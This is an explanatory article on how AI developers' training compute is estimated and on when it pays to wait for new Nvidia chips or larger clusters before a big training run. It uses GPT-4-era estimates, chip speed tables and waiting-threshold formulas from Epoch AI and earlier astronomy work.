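# Why AI developers wait for new chips and bigger clusters before their largest training runs

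## Training compute, chip generations and the slowdown after GPT-4

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their AI models on clusters, sets of tens of thousands of specialised chips with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies most of these chips (Google designs its own) and brings out a faster generation every year or two. Bigger clusters also become possible as builders finish new data centres and utilities connect them to power. A developer that wants to train its largest model yet can therefore start now with the chips it has or wait for faster chips or a bigger cluster.

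Waiting for new hardware may explain what happened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The computation used to train models had been growing very fast, but for about two years after the release, few developers used much more than GPT-4 had taken. Judging this explanation requires a way to count computation and some care with the speeds that chip makers advertise.

### Counting the computation in a training run

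A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps, and each step takes a huge amount of multiplying and adding. One multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP in its final training run. Four quantities determine it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

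Peak speed is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip could do if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. Chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips or for slower chips to catch up. When a part fails and the run has to go back to its last saved state, the work done since then is lost.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, chip count or training time, so outsiders estimate them. A widely used estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Its report *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. Nvidia lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 20,000 of them reach about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and could do 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The estimate therefore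 implies that the cluster averaged about 40% of its peak speed if training took 100 days, or 44% if it took 90.

That level is plausible, since Patel and Nishball report that developers were getting up to 40% on very large runs with the next chip, the H100, in 16-bit arithmetic. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, also using the hardware and the training time. Both estimates may well rest on the same reports about the cluster, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

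The formula also shows where waiting can help. A new chip generation raises the peak speed per chip, and a new building raises the number of chips. An H100 does 989 trillion FLOP/s, 3.2 times as many as an A100 in the same number format. If OpenAI had used 20,000 H100s instead of its A100s, at the same 40% utilization, the GPT-4 run would have taken about a month instead of three. However, developers have to wait before they can begin such a run. They can also train for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

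Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data, mostly by repeatedly guessing the next fragment of a document. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and, increasingly, to work through hard problems by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at about 100 to 1 until around September 2024, when new methods for "reasoning" models made it worthwhile to use far more compute on post-training. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. So "training compute" and "pretraining compute"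 are practically the same number for GPT-4, but they may be quite different for a model from 2025 or later.

Training compute excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which use a substantial amount of computing. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It estimates that pretraining GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in February 2025, cost roughly $200 million. A developer whose largest training run has stopped growing may still be using far more computing than it did a year earlier.

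### Number formats

Chips can store and multiply numbers in several formats, and the format affects their speed. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move, so recent chips do at least twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. Nvidia introduced FP8 support with the H100, and the older A100 lacks it. Nvidia rates each of the H100's arithmetic units at twice the speed of an A100 unit in the same format, and at four times the speed when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 uses a 16-bit format.

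Comparing clusters in different number formats can double the apparent gain in speed. Patel and Nishball find that a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 31.5 times the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster, but they divide the newer cluster's FP8 speed (198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) by the older one's BF16 speed (6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). In BF16, the newer cluster reaches 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 15.8 times the older one's speed.

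The larger figure is reasonable if the model learns just as well from FP8's coarser numbers, because the developer then finishes sooner. Patel and Nishball report that developers were already using FP8 for trillion-parameter runs in 2024. Utilisation was up to 35% in FP8, against 40% in BF16, so switching made training about 1.75 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Over 100 days, 100,000 H100s would deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8 or, by the same method, about 3.4 × 10²⁶ in BF16. These are 28 and 16 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and which one a developer gets depends as much on its training methods as on the chips.

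### Nvidia's chips since 2020

Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. This doubles the advertised speed, but developers mostly can't use sparsity when they train large models. For its newest chip, Rubin, Nvidia gives the training speeds as "dense", meaning without sparsity.

The other correction concerns what counts as one chip. The A100 and H100 each have a single compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. With Blackwell, Nvidia began putting two compute dies into one package, which it sells as one GPU. Its "GB200 Superchip" joins two of those packages to an ordinary processor. Nvidia advertises 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8 for the superchip, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per package. Without sparsity, the speed is 5 × 10¹⁵ per package, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per die. Some analysts count each die as a chip. *Model Size Scaling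 in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) does this, so its speeds for Blackwell and Rubin are half of Nvidia's figures without sparsity.

The table gives dense speeds per package, in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Chip | Announced | Available in volume | Peak BF16 | Peak FP8 | Compute dies per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 2020 | 312 | none | 1 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | Around January 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
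| GB200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | Spring 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | March 2025 | Second half of 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | August to October 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 2 |

The volume dates are less certain than the others. Nvidia (2020) had the A100 in full production on the day it announced the chip. The H100 took longer. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production*, expected the first systems that October, seven months after the announcement. By the quarter that ended in January 2023, Nvidia was earning much more from the H100 than from the A100, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. For the GB200, the table uses the date of a DIGITIMES report that large cloud companies were installing nearly 1,000 racks a week, with 72 chips in each. Rubin formally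 launched at a trade show in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, and brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of volume sales, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Since the H100, developers have usually known about a chip for most of a year or more before they could buy it in quantity.

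The steps between generations are uneven. BF16 speed rose 3.2 times from the A100 to the H100 and 2.5 times from the H100 to the GB200. The GB300 left both speeds where they were and added memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8, so how big a step it is for training depends heavily on whether a developer can train in the smaller format. (Comparing whole racks by their headline BF16 speeds gives an absurd result: 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the GB200 rack with sparsity and 288 × 10¹⁵ for the Rubin rack without it, as if the newer one were slower.)

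Peak speed is also only one factor in the formula. Nvidia projects that GB200 racks train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis's figure for GPT-4, four times as fast as the same number of H100s. Peak speed rises only 2.5-fold, so the rest of the gain would have to come from higher utilisation, thanks to faster links between the chips, or from a change of number format. The projection may be optimistic, since Nvidia sells the chips.

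### The gap after GPT-4

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, as Epoch AI noted in September 2025. At fivefold annual growth, a leading model would by then have used 56 times GPT-4's compute, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The post-GPT-4 gap is the compute a model would have used on this trend divided by the compute it actually used. For a model released *t* years after GPT-4 with *k* times its compute, the gap is 5ᵗ ÷ *k*, which is about 19 for a model released after two and a half years with three times GPT-4's compute. Growth rates are uncertain, but even at fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the gap is still above 10.

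After GPT-4, the best models fell behind the trend in training compute, but the largest did not always. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 22 times GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth over the 23 months between the two models also gives a factor of 22, so Grok-3 was on trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, used an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-fourteenth of what the trend implies. Before Grok-3, even the largest runs lagged behind the trend. Among earlier models for which Epoch AI gives a number, the largest is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of December 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

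Where developers disclose little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. In a test on models of known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Anthropic's model is more reliable, because the company has indicated that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Estimates for OpenAI's models are less certain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Nesov's account implies something near 2 × 10²⁶, in a model that was probably small for that much compute. If Nesov is right, GPT-4o was on trend, with no gap. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 also looks low, since Epoch AI itself says the model probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such errors probably can't explain the whole gap, but they make its size quite doubtful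 for any single OpenAI model.

The largest runs have since grown again. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached that level around the autumn of 2025.

Analysts were already citing hardware timing as an explanation while the gap was opening. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball wrote that capabilities had stalled at GPT-4's level because nobody had yet put much more compute into a single model. They added that OpenAI had more compute by then but had mostly used it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, which sounds more like a choice than a constraint.

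Hardware timing can account for the gap only if waiting made sense and developers actually waited. Waiting makes sense if a developer who holds off finishes sooner, or with more compute, than one who starts at once. For developers to have actually waited, they must have wanted to train something much larger in 2023 and 2024 and put it off until better chips or bigger clusters arrived. Either condition could hold without the other. Arithmetic can largely settle whether waiting pays off, but whether anyone waited depends on who had which chips, when they had them, and what they did with them.

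## How long to wait when computing gets steadily cheaper

New chips arrive in big steps and often late, but the problem is easier to analyze if we first assume that the computing speed a dollar buys rises smoothly. With this assumption, the problem has an exact solution, which shows how long a computation must be before waiting is worth considering.

### A job of fixed size

Astronomers solved the simplest case in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). They asked whether a researcher with a fixed budget and a calculation that would take years could finish sooner by waiting and then buying a faster computer. At the time, the computing power available at a given price doubled about every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law.

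Suppose the job would take *r* months on a computer bought today, and computers double in speed every *d* months at the same price. A researcher who waits *s* months gets a machine 2^(s/d) times as fast. Counting from today, the job then finishes after

finish time = s + r × 2^(−s/d)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the second term, at first by about r × ln 2 ÷ d months, where ln 2 (about 0.693) is the natural logarithm of 2. Waiting therefore pays only if that saving is more than one month, which means

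r > d ÷ ln 2

For a doubling time of 18 months, this waiting threshold is 26 months. A job that would take less than that on current hardware finishes soonest if it starts immediately. A longer wait doesn't help, because each extra month of waiting saves less computing time than the one before.

If a job is above the threshold, the researcher gets the result soonest by waiting until the job would take 26 months on the machines then for sale. At that point, one more month of waiting saves one month of computing. The best wait is 26 × ln(r ÷ 26) months, where r is the number of months the job would take on today's machines. For example, if the job would take 41.2 months today, the researcher should wait a year, buy a machine 1.6 times as fast and run the job for 26 months. The result arrives only 3.25 months earlier than it would have with an immediate start. A 52-month job, twice the threshold,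 finishes eight months sooner after an 18-month wait.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, derived the same threshold (2.17 years) for a race between two research groups, one of which starts at once while the other waits for a faster computer. The group that starts at once wins if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years on today's best machine. Frenkel stresses that the threshold applies to elapsed time, not processor time. The distinction matters a lot for AI because training runs use many chips at once. Estimates put GPT-4's run at roughly 5,000 to 6,500 chip-years, but with 20,000 to 25,000 chips it took only about three months.

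Some researchers have applied the 26-month rule to their own work. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes an astronomy project that ran on a purpose-built parallel computer. Processors became four times as fast soon after the team finished building it, but the team found that its calculations fell below the 26-month threshold and concluded that it had been right not to wait.

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips, the computing speed a dollar buys, has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It therefore doubles every 1.7 years, and the threshold, the run length above which waiting gets a result sooner, is about 30 months. A three-month training run is a tenth of that. Waiting a month for slightly better chips would shorten the run by about three days, so it would finish almost four weeks later. A developer who wants a model of a set size therefore shouldn't wait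 for gradual improvement.

### A fixed deadline

Developers of leading models rarely aim for a set amount of computation. They want as much as they can get before they need to release a model, and they have to decide when to buy the chips and start training. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), written for Epoch AI, analyses this version of the problem.

Let *T* be the deadline and *S* the date on which the developer spends its whole budget on chips and starts training. Price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g*, so a dollar spent on date *S* buys a speed of H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS), where H₀ is what a dollar buys at date zero. (A rate of 0.3 means growth by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, each year.) The chips then run until the deadline:

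compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

Suppose the developer puts off the purchase by a short time δ. The chips it buys are faster by a fraction g × δ, but the run, whose length is L = T − S, gets shorter by a fraction δ ÷ L. The gain and the loss are equal when g = 1 ÷ L, so the best run length is

L = 1 ÷ g

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of compute per dollar with respect to *S* is H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1 ÷ g.

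This threshold, 1 ÷ *g*, is the same as the astronomers', since a doubling time of *d* corresponds to a growth rate *g* of ln 2 ÷ *d*. A developer with a fixed job shorter than the threshold should start at once, whereas a developer with a fixed deadline and a run shorter than the threshold should have started earlier, because a longer run on slightly worse chips would have done more computing for the same money.

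In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Filan compared the falling price of computing to a reverse interest rate, because the same money is more useful later than now. Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave the extreme example of a ten-year training run, which a rival who started in the final year would easily beat. Even if only chips improved, by a factor of 1.35 a year, the rival would get 1.5 times as much compute per dollar in one year as the first developer got in ten.

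The answer depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues considered chips, software and budgets. Their corrected results are:

| What improves with time | Combined growth rate per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
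| Chips and budgets, with new chips joining during the run | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips, software and budgets, with new chips joining during the run | no simple sum | 10.2 months |

The chip rate of 0.281 per year comes from an earlier estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. One divided by 0.281 is about 3.6 years, so if chip improvement were the only factor, a training run could sensibly last far longer than any developer has tried.

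Better training methods shorten the longest sensible run because they let a developer reach the same quality with less compute. A run that starts later can use newer methods, just as it can use faster chips. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Adding this to the chip rate gives 0.822, which reduces the longest sensible run to 1.2 years. They regarded the efficiency estimate as the weakest number in the calculation because it came from image-recognition models and predated much of what developers now know about training language models.

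Budgets have an even larger effect. The compute in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 a year, and chips accounted for only 0.281 of that. The other 1.03 came from spending, which was rising by a factor of 2.8 a year. A developer that spends its money all at once does better to wait until its budget has grown. With chips improving and budgets growing, the limit is 9.1 months, and software improvements lower it to 6.5.

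An early version of the article put budget growth at 3.84 a year instead of 1.03, which gave 2.5 months instead of 6.5. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the error in 2023, but their conclusion still gives 2.5 months as the bottom of the range, and the copy on the forum LessWrong keeps the uncorrected calculation.

### Adding chips during the run

So far we have assumed that the developer buys everything on day one. In practice, it can save a half-trained model, add more chips and continue training. A developer that can do this has no reason to wait for a bigger budget.

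If a developer's money grows at the rate gᵢ and chips improve at the rate gₕ, delaying the start by a short time δ makes its starting cluster larger by a fraction (gₕ + gᵢ) × δ. Over the rest of the period *L*, this adds (gₕ + gᵢ) × δ × L to the compute. But without the delay, the developer would still have spent the money that arrived during δ on chips, and those chips would have run for nearly all of *L*. Their contribution, gᵢ × δ × L, is therefore not a gain from waiting. The remaining gain is gₕ × δ × L, against a loss of δ from the shorter run, so the best length is 1 ÷ gₕ, or 3.6 years, the same as if the budget had never grown.

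Improving software brings the budget back in. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that a developer more or less settles its training method when the run starts. A delay then improves the method for the whole run, including the work that later chips do. In May 2026 they added a formula for this case, which can be written as

gₕ × L + gₛ × M = 1

where gₛ is the rate of software progress and *M* is the run's total compute, measured in years of work by the starting cluster. If no chips join, *M* equals *L* and the formula reduces to the second row of the table, 1.2 years. When money keeps arriving, chips that join later make *M* larger than *L*, so there is more compute for the better software to improve. With the 2022 growth rates the best run lasts 10.2 months and does as much work as the starting cluster alone would do in about 17 months.

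The formula leaves out the drawbacks of moving a half-trained model to new chips. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run*, one commenter pointed out that developers already save their models regularly and could carry a run through upgrades to both hardware and methods. Another replied that each new chip changes the balance between memory, arithmetic and communication, which changes the best shape for a model, so a model designed for the old chip uses the new one less well. Switching to a coarser number format may also destabilise training unless the developer changes the model's design.

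The second commenter's best example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept one run going for months while it changed the design, the settings and the version of the game. It then trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun needed 20% of the training to win 98% of its games against the old system. This is one case from a game, and much of the gain came from what OpenAI had learned in the meantime, but it shows how much training a long run can waste by starting with early methods.

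A commenter in the same thread suggested naming the problem after Craig Venter. The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and in 1998 still expected to need five more years. Venter then founded a company to do the job in two years with newer technology. By the commenter's account, the public project also switched methods, and the two finished their first drafts at about the same time. On the podcast, Sevilla told a simpler version in which the later project finished first. The commenter's version is closer to the argument for upgrading during a run, since the older project kept up by changing methods halfway.

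### Renting chips, and keeping them

A developer that rents its chips has a stronger reason to start late than one that buys them. Buying early has some value because the developer can use the chips for longer before the deadline. A renter pays only for the hours it uses, and those hours get cheaper as the deadline approaches. At a growth rate of 0.3, a dollar of rent in the last week buys about 25% more compute than a dollar spent nine months earlier. Taken literally, this reasoning implies that a renter should wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number of chips for a very short time.

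A developer can shorten a training run only so far by renting more chips. Communication between chips slows the run once too many work on one model, and a huge cluster is available at short notice only if someone has one standing idle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives figures for how long hardware takes to obtain. Cloud customers can often use hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months with almost no wait, which is enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year, and building a new data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. For the largest runs, someone therefore has to commit to the hardware long before training starts, even if the developer formally rents it, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's cloud.

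The formula assigns the full price of the chips to a single training run, as though they became worthless at the deadline. But developers keep using them for experiments, later models and serving customers. A fairer calculation would charge the run only for the months it uses the chips, as if the developer were renting them, which weakens the case for long runs. This and the rent argument are good reasons to treat 1 ÷ g as an upper limit on sensible run lengths and to expect actual runs to be shorter.

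Sevilla and colleagues gave further reasons to expect shorter runs. Developers can't predict progress exactly, so it is unwise to tie up money in one long project. Hardware also breaks. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 servers, the engineers could rarely keep the run going for more than a day or two before a failure needed attention.

They also answered the objection that developers don't work to fixed deadlines. They argued that many labs start runs at different times, so in any given quarter the largest new model will come from the lab that started closest to the best time. This argument holds only if the labs have similar budgets. A lab with several times as much money as the others can start at a poor time and still release the largest model.

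### Newer growth rates

In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Epoch AI revised the limit to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months, for the case in which both chips and software improve (Emberson and Edelman, 2025). The estimate assumes that software improves threefold a year (range 2 to 6) and that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35 a year (range 1.25 to 1.47).

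This is easy to check by hand. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.099 and 0.300, which add up to 1.399, and 1 ÷ 1.399 is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The low ends of the two ranges give 13.1 months and the high ends give 5.5 months, close to the published interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from software, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the total rate.

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this update, reasoning that with enough engineering effort a developer can add newly bought chips during the run. But in the formula that Sevilla and colleagues added a year later, growing budgets change the result unless software stops improving. If training budgets grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, Epoch AI's current figure for training costs, the formula gives about 6.4 months instead of 8.6. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but it suggests that 8.6 months is somewhat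 high even as an upper limit.

Newer estimates of software progress disagree more widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' benchmark results with their training compute and found that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 6 a year. Among the models with the best training methods, the central estimate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) arrived at only 2.1 a year for language-model pretraining. With chips improving at the newer rate of 1.49 a year, these estimates give the following limits when *L* is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates:

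| Yearly improvement in software | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| 2.1 times | 10.5 months |
| 3 times | 8.0 months |
| 6 times | 5.5 months |
| 9 times | 4.6 months |

In the low estimate, 88% of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer gets much of the benefit by training a bigger model, whether or not it waits. If waiting brings only the remaining 12%, the limit goes back up to about two years. That is probably too high, because someone still has to invent the techniques that work at large scale, which takes time.

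The falling cost of training GPT-2 suggests a value in between. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $100,000 to train the model in 2019, and five years later he trained an equivalent one for about $700, as Sevilla told Filan. Better chips and software together cut the cost 143-fold, or by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate of improvement, a run should last at most a year.

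### How long training runs have lasted

Epoch AI has collected the training times of notable models since 2010. They have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year across all fields. The largest language models show a different pattern:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 38 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 |
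| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 |

Training times rose sixfold in the three years before GPT-4 and then stopped rising. Emberson and Edelman fitted a trend to 38 models, each among the five largest at its release, and found that training times had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. If GPT-4's training time had grown at that rate, the largest run of early 2025 would have taken about six months, but Grok 3 took three. The list of models is short, and developers have become more secretive, so it may be missing longer runs.

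On that trend, run lengths reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A run that lasts three months in the spring of 2024 and grows by a factor of 1.4 a year reaches 8.6 months a little over three years later. Starting instead from Grok 3's 90 days in February 2025, it takes until the spring of 2028. Once training times stop growing, developers will need more chips to keep compute rising as fast, because without the factor of 1.4, the current fivefold yearly growth would drop to about 3.6-fold.

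The longest runs on the list trained game-playing systems rather than large language models. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, took 296 days. DreamerV3, from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, took 272 days but used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days in 2023 and used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

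All this fits a ceiling of around nine months reasonably well, but that doesn't show that developers reason according to the formula. In the spring of 2023, a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers set out to test whether they do. The student merged several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs and kept the 95 with enough information. Most of the excluded runs had no recorded length. To match the formula, the student counted the full purchase price of the chips as the cost of each run. The student calculated compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of 30%.

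The ceilings mostly survived. The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, and that exceeded only the strictest limit, which by then stood at 5.4 months because of a newer software estimate. (The OpenAI Five figure in Epoch AI's present list, almost ten months, would also have broken the 9.1-month limit for chips and budgets.)

The reasoning behind the ceilings fit the data much worse. A developer that chooses its start date to get the most compute per dollar should buy up-to-date chips, but the average run used a chip 2.54 years old, which roughly halved its computing speed per dollar. Among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average chip was three years old. The formula also implies that longer runs use older and less efficient chips. The student found no such relationship within any single year except 2016, which had only four runs. Compute per dollar also rose strongly with training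 time, which would be unlikely if most runs were already near the best length.

The student also asked researchers how they chose their run lengths. Many didn't reply or couldn't say. Some people around EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trains open models, said that hardware and software progress were too unpredictable to plan around. They also said that GPT-4's training run took longer because OpenAI changed chips partway through, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. The student was more than 95% confident that the formula didn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths so far, and 85% confident that it wouldn't in the future. The student still thought the ceilings were plausible and offered a cruder one of about six months for runs before 2030, because almost no run had lasted longer.

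The test is convincing about ordinary research but is weaker evidence about the largest developers. Most of the 95 runs were small, and university groups use whatever chips they already have. Even the "large" runs started at 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The correlation between training time and compute per dollar is also partly automatic, because compute per dollar is training time multiplied by the speed a dollar buys, and the training times ranged from hours to months. The finding about old chips is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4 itself came out almost three years after Nvidia announced the A100, the chip OpenAI used to train it.

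An Epoch AI researcher who later revisited the subject largely accepted the point about motives. The researcher wrote that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving during training against how much attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late. The researcher still considered the argument about waiting sound as an upper bound of about a year, and expected that bound to hold while hardware and software kept improving at recent rates.

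On that account, three-month runs make sense even though the ceiling is near nine months. The compute from a run of length *L*, as a share of the most achievable by the same deadline, is gL × e^(1 − gL). With the 8.6-month optimum, a 95-day run gets about 69% of the maximum. The developer gives up less than a third of its effective compute per dollar, but its chips are free for other work for more than five extra months. It can also release sooner if it doesn't wait for the deadline.

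After GPT-4, developers could have trained for longer on the same cluster, but they didn't. A run of 8.6 months would have had 2.8 times the compute of a 95-day run. This would have closed only a small part of the post-GPT-4 gap, which was about nineteenfold for a typical leading model in late 2025. Still, developers were evidently willing to give up some compute to finish earlier, and the same impatience would have made them reluctant to wait for hardware.

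Gradual progress gave developers little reason to wait. Suppose a developer with three months left before a deadline considers starting a month late. Chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, software by 3 and budgets by 3.5, and the developer can't add chips later, which is the assumption most favourable to waiting. The delay gives the developer 26% more effective compute in each remaining month but shortens the run by a third, so the total is 16% lower. Waiting could increase the total only if one of these factors jumped. Price-performance did move unevenly in the years after GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that it grew by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

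## When waiting for one new chip or one bigger cluster pays

The computing power available to an AI developer changes little for most of a year, and then a new chip ships or a new building opens and the developer can train several times as fast. A jump like this can justify delaying even a three-month run, which would be far too short to gain from waiting if progress were smooth. Whether to wait depends on how big the jump is, how far off it is, and how long the run would take on the developer's current hardware.

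### The waiting threshold for a single jump

Suppose a run would take *N* months on current hardware, and hardware that does *r* times as much computing for the same money will be ready in *w* months. A developer that starts now finishes in month *N*. One that waits finishes in month w + N ÷ r, so waiting gives an earlier finish if

w + N ÷ r < N

Moving N ÷ r to the right gives w < N × (1 − 1/r), the longest wait that pays. Solving for *N* instead gives the waiting threshold:

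N > w × r ÷ (r − 1)

This illustration makes three simplifying assumptions, none of them quite true: the new hardware arrives on the promised day, it runs at full speed at once, and the developer loses only time by waiting.

The same threshold holds for a developer that has a fixed deadline *T* and wants as much compute as possible before it. Waiting gives the equivalent of r × (T − w) months of computing on the old hardware, while starting now gives *T* months, so waiting gives more if T > w × r ÷ (r − 1). If the deadline is in 12 months and chips 2.5 times as fast arrive in six, waiting gives the equivalent of 15 months, or 25% more than starting now.

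If a run would take three months on current chips, about the length of GPT-4's, and a new chip is 2.5 times as good, the longest worthwhile wait is 3 × (1 − 1/2.5), or 1.8 months. If a run would take 12 months on 25,000 chips and a cluster of 100,000 of the same chips is under construction, *r* is 4, assuming utilisation stays the same, and the longest worthwhile wait is nine months. The run takes 300,000 chip-months on either cluster, so a developer that rents chips by the hour pays the same for both.

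These two cases differ in both the length of the run and the size of the jump. Swapping the jumps separates the two effects:

| Run length on current hardware | Jump | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Chip 2.5 times as good | 1.8 months |
| 3 months | Cluster 4 times as large | 2.25 months |
| 12 months | Chip 2.5 times as good | 7.2 months |
| 12 months | Cluster 4 times as large | 9 months |

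Whether waiting is worthwhile depends much more on the length of the run than on the kind of hardware. Even an infinitely fast computer isn't worth a three-month wait if the run would take three months today. So waiting most of a year makes sense only if the developer wants a model that would take about a year or more to train on its present cluster.

A developer whose training run would take 12 months is usually short of chips. Training times have stayed near three months, so the job is about four times too big for the cluster, and a cluster four times as large would fix that with the same chips. Clusters can grow as far as the builder can pay for and power them. New chips have brought smaller gains. The biggest step in peak BF16 speed since the A100 was 3.2-fold, and speed per dollar has improved much less than speed.

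### What each chip generation adds per dollar

The *r* in the formula is a gain for the same money, so it has to include price. Price is usually measured as total cost of ownership, which covers the chip, its server, the building, power and upkeep over the chip's life. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that a large cloud company pays about $250,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, including networking and storage, and about $3.9 million for a 72-chip GB200 rack, or roughly $31,000 and $54,000 per chip. Running costs rise less, although a GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts and an H100 draws 700. Overall, a GB200 chip costs about 1.6 times as much to own, so it has to train at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying.

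The GB200's peak BF16 speed is 2.5 times the H100's, so at equal utilisation its performance per dollar is only about 1.56 times as high. This cuts the longest sensible wait for a three-month run from 1.8 months to 1.1. The 1.8-month figure assumes 2.5 times the performance per dollar, which would require a GB200 to train a very large model four times as fast as an H100, as Nvidia projects.

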